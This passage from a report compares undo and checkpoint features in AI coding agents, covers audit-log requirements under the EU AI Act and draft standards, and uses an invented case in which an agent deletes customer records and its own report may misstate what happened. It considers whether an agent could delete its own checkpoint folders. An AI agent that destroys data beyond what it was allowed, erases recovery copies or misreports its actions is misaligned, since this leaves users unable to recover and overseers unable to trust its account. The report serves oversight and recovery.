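Keeping every record helps recovery, but storage use can grow quickly. Each LangGraph checkpoint contains the conversation so far, so a long run could store the same content repeatedly, as SWE-agent's records do, unless the storage software removes the duplicates.

By contrast, the second version of Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, turned checkpoints off by default. The company's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that it did so because the storage adds up and "most users never use /rollback". The first version's clean-up routine did nothing, so its store could grow without limit.

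For users who turn it on, Hermes has a simple form of selective repair. It records a fingerprint of every file it writes with its editing tools. During a rollback, it restores a file only if the current contents still match the fingerprint, so it doesn't overwrite a person's later edits. It saves the current state first, in case the rollback is a mistake. But if the agent damages a file with a shell command, the contents no longer match the fingerprint, and Hermes will presumably treat the damage as a person's edit and skip the file. It lists the files it skipped and offers a full restore as an option.

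Hermes also makes no checkpoints when the agent works inside a container, a common kind of sandbox, so users who isolate the agent to limit the harm it can do can't use checkpoints to undo that harm. Hermes skips files over 10 MB and projects with more than 50,000 files, and the agent keeps working if a snapshot fails. This keeps the tool convenient, but a user who hasn't looked at the checkpoint list may not find out that something wasn't saved until they try to restore it.

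### Checkpoints in commercial products

Most commercial coding agents now have some way to undo file changes. Anthropic, Cursor, Google's *Checkpointing* and Replit describe theirs as follows:

| Product | What it saves, and when | What a normal rollback doesn't restore | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, before each user prompt | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, linked files | Yes |
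| Cursor | Files the agent modifies, before significant changes | A person's own edits | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call, before an approved file change | Anything outside the project | No |
| Replit | Files, conversation, settings and the development database, at milestones | The development database unless the user selects it, and the production database | Yes |

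Claude Code's rewind function cannot restore a folder that the agent removes with the shell command `rm`. This gap is serious because agents often delete things through shell commands. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit for agents that developers build with Anthropic's software development kit, where checkpoints cover only the three tools that write and edit files. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

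Cursor deliberately leaves out the button for restoring checkpoints in cloud and background sessions, according to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* about a version from April 2026. People are least likely to be watching these sessions. According to an older Cursor page, the program cleans up checkpoints automatically. Deleting a chat also deletes its checkpoints, according to another forum thread, *Checkpoint storage question*, so a user who deletes a chat after a bad session may lose the checkpoints needed to undo the agent's changes.

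When a Gemini CLI user restores a checkpoint, the program proposes the original tool call again. This is useful after an accidental interruption, but a user who is undoing a harmful command has to notice that the same command is waiting for approval.

Replit comes closest to covering the invented case, because its checkpoints include the development database. Customers have to restore the production database separately, with point-in-time recovery. Replit's agent creates the checkpoints itself at certain stages of its work, such as when it finishes a feature or before it attempts a critical repair, so the user can't count on having one from just before a mistake. Each checkpoint also has a description, written by the AI, of what it had accomplished. Since that description is the agent's own account, anyone choosing a checkpoint should rely on the timestamp and preview instead.

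Published accounts differ on whether Codex has a built-in undo command. In March, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Feature Flags and TUI Tuning*, described one as stable but off by default. A month later, Vaughan (2026), in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, wrote that OpenAI had removed an experimental undo command because it caused more problems than it solved. According to this later post, version 0.125 had no production-ready built-in undo, and users had to rely on Git. The later post is more specific about the version, but Codex changes quickly, so users should check whether their own copy has the command.

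According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex's cloud sessions work on a copy of the project cloned from GitHub, so they don't change the files on the user's machine. Enterprise and education customers can also get audit logs through OpenAI's Compliance API. These logs are harder for an agent to alter than a file on the user's machine, though they come from the same company that makes the model and the harness.

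Among other coding tools, Cline and Kilo enable checkpoints by default, while Tabnine and IBM do not. Tabnine's checkpoints depend on Git and fail silently if it is missing. GitHub's Copilot CLI can return a project to its state just before a chosen prompt.

Cline tells users that with checkpoints, "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." This is fair for a bad edit to a project file, but believing it would be risky for anyone whose agent can reach a customer database or a mail service. In the invented case, the agent changed rows on a database server and sent messages, so the file checkpoints of Cline, Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI would have contained none of the 300 customers' records.

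None of these companies promises that its agent can't delete the checkpoints. Gemini CLI, Hermes and IBM's Bob Shell keep theirs in hidden folders in the user's home directory. An agent whose shell runs under the user's account could presumably delete those folders, unless a sandbox confines it to the project. Hermes doesn't include its checkpoint store in its checkpoints, so it would have no copy to restore. Replit's checkpoints survived a deletion by its agent in July 2025, but that doesn't show whether an agent with broader credentials could delete them.

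A user can safely test whether an agent can write to the checkpoint folder. In an empty project, the user asks the agent to create a harmless file in that folder, then looks there for the file. If the file is there, the agent can probably also delete the folder's contents.

### How many people use any of this

There appears to be no published figure for how many companies anchor their agents' logs, compare them with an independent record or keep backups that their agents can't delete. There is also no reliable figure for how often people use the undo features in coding agents. Nous Research says that most Hermes users never roll back, but it gives no number, and the claim covers only one product.

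Two surveys suggest that businesses commonly need to recover from agents' actions. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agents' failures. Kodathala cites another, in which 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an agent in the previous year. These figures don't show what the businesses used to recover. Reversing an action could mean retyping a deleted address or restoring a database.

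Low use would also be a poor reason to leave checkpoints off. People seldom use a backup, but it is valuable when they have no other copy. It would be more informative to know how many companies have recently completed a test restore from a copy outside the agent's reach.

### Legal duties and draft standards

Law may push companies to keep better logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the dates on which this duty starts to apply:

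| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices |

Both dates are later than those in the original Act. Articles 19 and 26 also require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. A company that relied on a coding agent's 30-day default would fall well short. The agent in the invented case, which merges duplicate customers, would probably not count as high-risk.

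Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute about what a system did. A company could comply with automatic logs that no outsider could check. The article also covers only logging, so compliance doesn't ensure that anyone can restore the data.

The logging duty need not conflict with a customer's right to erasure. EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, but a record that an event took place seldom has to include the customer's full address. If a company separated the record of an event from its content, as aiAuthZ does, it could keep the record for the required period and delete the content earlier.

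Standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, numbered 24970. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a draft on agents' identity and authorization, called AIMS, which requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Under AIMS, a user's click to confirm an action in the agent's own interface isn't enough to authorize it, and a separate authorization server has to issue the permission. AIMS is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

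*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the seven fields the AIMS draft requires in every audit record include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. This matters for recovery because a harness that logged only those fields at 14:07 could record that the agent asked to delete customers but not which 300. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends logging the arguments. The US standards agency NIST has a draft on documenting AI, but it covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later.

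Until such standards settle, buyers can write their own requirements. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that any claim about an agent should specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A supplier's promise that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" specifies none of these. The company in the invented case could ask for something narrower:

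| Element | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 2 of its data policy, under which an agent may delete a customer only with a named person's approval |
| Actions and period | Every customer deletion by the agent's account in one calendar month |
| Records and writers | The database's log, written by the database, and the approvals, written by the authorization server |
| Verdict | One deletion without an approval disproves the claim, and a gap in either log otherwise leaves it undecided |

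The deletion at 14:07 would disprove this claim, provided the list of approvals was complete, whatever the agent's report said.
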